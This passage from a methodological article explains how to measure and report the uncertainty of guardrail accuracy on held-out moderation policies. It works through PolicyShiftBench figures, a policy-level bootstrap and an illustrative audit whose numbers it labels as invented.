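If writing a policy takes as much work as labelling C items, the most efficient number of items per policy is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ). For C = 40 and ρ = 0.1, that is about 19. DynaBench has a separate policy for each test conversation, which keeps the design effect small but leaves too few items to score any policy separately.

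### A real test with 12 policies

PolicyShiftBench closely matches the worked example. It has 12 held-out policies and 1,000 items, and the PolicyShiftGuard-7B guardrail is 69.9% accurate on them. The paper breaks this result down by risk category.

| Category | Held-out policies | Items | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, base model | PolicyShiftGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content | 1 | 66 | 90.9% | 95.5% |
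| Violence and hate | 2 | 169 | 55.0% | 76.9% |
| Regulated goods | 2 | 113 | 92.0% | 72.6% |
| Brands and copyright | 2 | 169 | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| Cultural and religious sensitivity | 3 | 255 | 45.5% | 80.8% |
| Privacy | 1 | 150 | 4.7% | 15.3% |
| Text in images | 1 | 78 | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| All | 12 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 69.9% |

The held-out privacy policy is for an identity-verification service and blocks every image that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. All four privacy policies in the training data block images that do show one, so the guardrail had to reverse what it had learned, and it mostly failed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 92.0% on the same items, so the policy can be followed.

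Without the privacy items, PolicyShiftGuard-7B would have scored 79.5%, so one policy out of 12 moves the result by almost 10 points. Treating the seven categories as clusters gives a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 1.5 from the usual formula. It also gives a correlation between 0.2 and 0.3. These estimates are rough because there are only seven clusters, and clustering by policy would be better.

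The paper measures uncertainty by the variation between repeated runs of the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which is ±0.0 for this guardrail. The paper states that this leaves out variation from training, the choice of test items and annotation. The measure also can't show how the score would change with a different set of 12 policies, because every run uses the same ones.

Miller's analysis explains why more runs don't help. He splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answers:

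Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here x is the model's expected score on a question, σ² is the variance of its answers to that question, and K is the number of runs. Increasing K shrinks only the second part, which is already close to zero for PolicyShiftGuard-7B. Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, also makes runs agree, but Miller advises against it. In one of his examples, a lower temperature triples the variance that comes from the questions.

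### Resampling by policy

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test results. To measure uncertainty about policies, it must draw whole policies:

1. Draw 12 policies at random from the original 12, allowing repeats.
2. Include every item each time its policy is drawn, and compute the score.
3. Repeat several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

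If the evaluator drew individual items instead, every sample would contain all 12 policies in nearly their original proportions, and the standard error would again be about 1.4 points. Drawing whole policies leaves the privacy policy out of about 35% of the samples and includes it at least twice in 26%, so the interval reflects how much the result depends on that policy. PolicyShiftBench's 1,000 items also use only 152 images, so an image that is hard to interpret can cause errors under several policies. A full analysis would account for this too.

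With only a dozen policies, even this interval tends to be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred datapoints, and an effective sample of 108 is well below that. Taking the standard error's multiplier from the t distribution is a simple improvement that allows for the small number of policies. The multiplier is 2.20 for 12 policies and 4.3 for three, compared with 1.96 under the normal approximation. In the worked example, which has 12 policies, this widens the interval from ±8.6 to ±9.7 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered and paired intervals from item-level results.

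The improvement over the base model is often more certain than the score itself, because both models are tested on the same policies, and a policy that is hard for both affects the difference less than it affects either score. In PolicyShiftBench, training raised accuracy by 19.2 points. Clustering by category again, the standard error of that gain is about 7 points if the two models' results are paired, and about 13 if they are treated as independent. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

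Small differences between guardrails are harder to establish. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models. Under the same assumptions, a test with an effective sample of 108 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points.

### Relating score to novelty

A plot with one point per policy shows the differences within the "familiar" and "new" bands that averages hide. The horizontal axis shows the policy's decision distance from the nearest training policy, and the vertical axis shows the guardrail's score. A second mark at the same horizontal position shows the base model's score, and a label gives the number of rules in the policy.

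The evaluator needs the base-model score because new policies may also be harder, and the length because a policy with 30 rules may be difficult even if every rule is familiar. With enough policies, a regression can account for both:

score = a + b × novelty + c × base-model score + e × number of rules + error

The slope b estimates how the guardrail's score changes with novelty among policies of the same length on which the base model does equally well. It should be reported with an interval that treats each policy as a single observation. A common rule of thumb is at least ten observations per predictor, or 30 policies here. With fewer, it is safer to plot the guardrail's gain over the base model against novelty and report only that slope.

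Few published results allow even the simpler analysis. Results on the three benchmarks in *UniGuard* suggest that adding training policies helps less as distance from training increases, but without measured distances, we can't estimate a slope.

### Why the threshold comes first

An evaluator who has already seen the scores can nearly always find a reasonable definition of "new" that gives a preferred result. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scores 69.9% on PolicyShiftBench if every held-out policy counts as new. The researchers kept the identity-verification policy in, but someone who wanted a higher score could argue that it concerns valid input rather than safety, and drop it to get 79.5%. A critic could count only complete reversals of the training policies, of which this policy is the clearest example, and report 15.3%.

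The evaluator should choose the distance measure, the threshold, the test items and any grounds for exclusion before running any model, and record them in a dated document. If the threshold later looks like a mistake, the evaluator can report results under both the original and revised thresholds.

### A complete audit

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a guardrail on a reference set of 60 policies, 12 covering standard harms and 48 covering business rules. An evaluator has six held-out policies with 100 items each, half of them violations, and has deliberately included cases near the boundaries. Before running anything, the evaluator decides to count a policy as new if its decision distance from the nearest training policy is at least 0.20.

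The base model receives each policy in its prompt, as the guardrail does. For the policy-free baseline, the guardrail gets a prompt that asks for its ordinary judgement, instead of the empty list of rules used in *LPG*. All the numbers are invented.

| Held-out policy | Nearest policy in the reference set | Rules | Wording distance | Decision distance | Policy-free baseline | Guardrail score | Base-model score |
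|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons ban, reworded | Weapons ban | 4 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Workplace harassment | Harassment | 6 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 88% | 90% | 87% |
| Bank accounts from age 16 | Bank accounts from age 18 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 58% | 78% | 70% |
| Forum for licensed gunsmiths | Weapons ban | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 52% | 70% | 65% |
| Favouring a bank's own products | Recommending shares | 7 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 52% | 70% | 60% |
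| Cheating in online games | Fraud | 12 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 68% | 75% | 70% |

The guardrail averages 79.5% across the six policies, but the first two are familiar. On the four new ones it averages 73%, compared with 66% for the base model. The four gains are 8, 5, 10 and 5 points, with a mean of 7 and a 95% t-interval from 3 to 11.

These four policies aren't equally good evidence. Compared with the policy-free baseline, supplying the policy adds 18 to 20 points for the age limit, the gunsmiths' forum and the bank's products, but only 7 for the games policy. The guardrail could therefore already recognize many of the games violations without being given the rule.

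The guardrail's score falls by 4.8 points for each 0.1 increase in decision distance (interval 3.3 to 6.2), while the base model's falls by 6.0, so the gain from training rises by 1.2 points (interval 0.2 to 2.3). Without the base model's score for comparison, the guardrail's decline would look like poor generalization. Much of the rise in the gain probably occurs because the base model makes more mistakes on the new policies, which leaves more for training to correct. Training removed a quarter of the base model's errors on both the reworded weapons ban and the bank's product rule.

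Six policies are too few for the full regression. Decision distance and base-model score are almost perfectly correlated across them (−0.99), so the audit can't show whether the newer policies are harder because they are new or for some other reason.

The choice of measure matters too. If the evaluator had defined "new" as a wording distance of at least 0.30, the reworded weapons ban would have counted as new and the changed age limit as familiar. The guardrail's score on "new" policies would then have been 80%.

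The audit supports this claim: "Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 11), from 66% to 73%, on four policies absent from the fine-tuning data. Each policy required a different verdict from its nearest training policy on at least 35% of our test items, which we chose to include boundary cases."

It doesn't support the stronger claim that "the guardrail is 80% accurate on unseen policies and generalizes to any rules a customer writes". The 80% depends on the two familiar policies, and even as an estimate of average accuracy on similar mixtures of policies, it has an interval of 69% to 90%. The evaluator also chose the six policies instead of sampling them from those that customers use. The interval for the gain has the same limitation because it treats the four new policies as a random sample of similar ones.

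### What a report must disclose

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reprints an author checklist with a useful requirement: authors should state which sources of variation their error bars capture and how they calculated them. A report on held-out policies should include that and the following:

- the stage of training that excluded the policies, and the reference set used to measure their novelty
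- how many policies there are, how the evaluator chose them, and how many items and rules each has
- each policy's wording distance and decision distance, with a description of the items behind the second figure
- the threshold for "new", and when the evaluator fixed it
- the guardrail score, base-model score and policy-free baseline for every policy, not only the averages
- an interval that treats the policy as the unit, and an estimate of the labelling error rate
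- whether anyone used the held-out policies, or others from the same domain, to guide development
- which pretraining and safety-training data the evaluator could search, and what the search found. For a closed model, the entry should read "exposure unknown".
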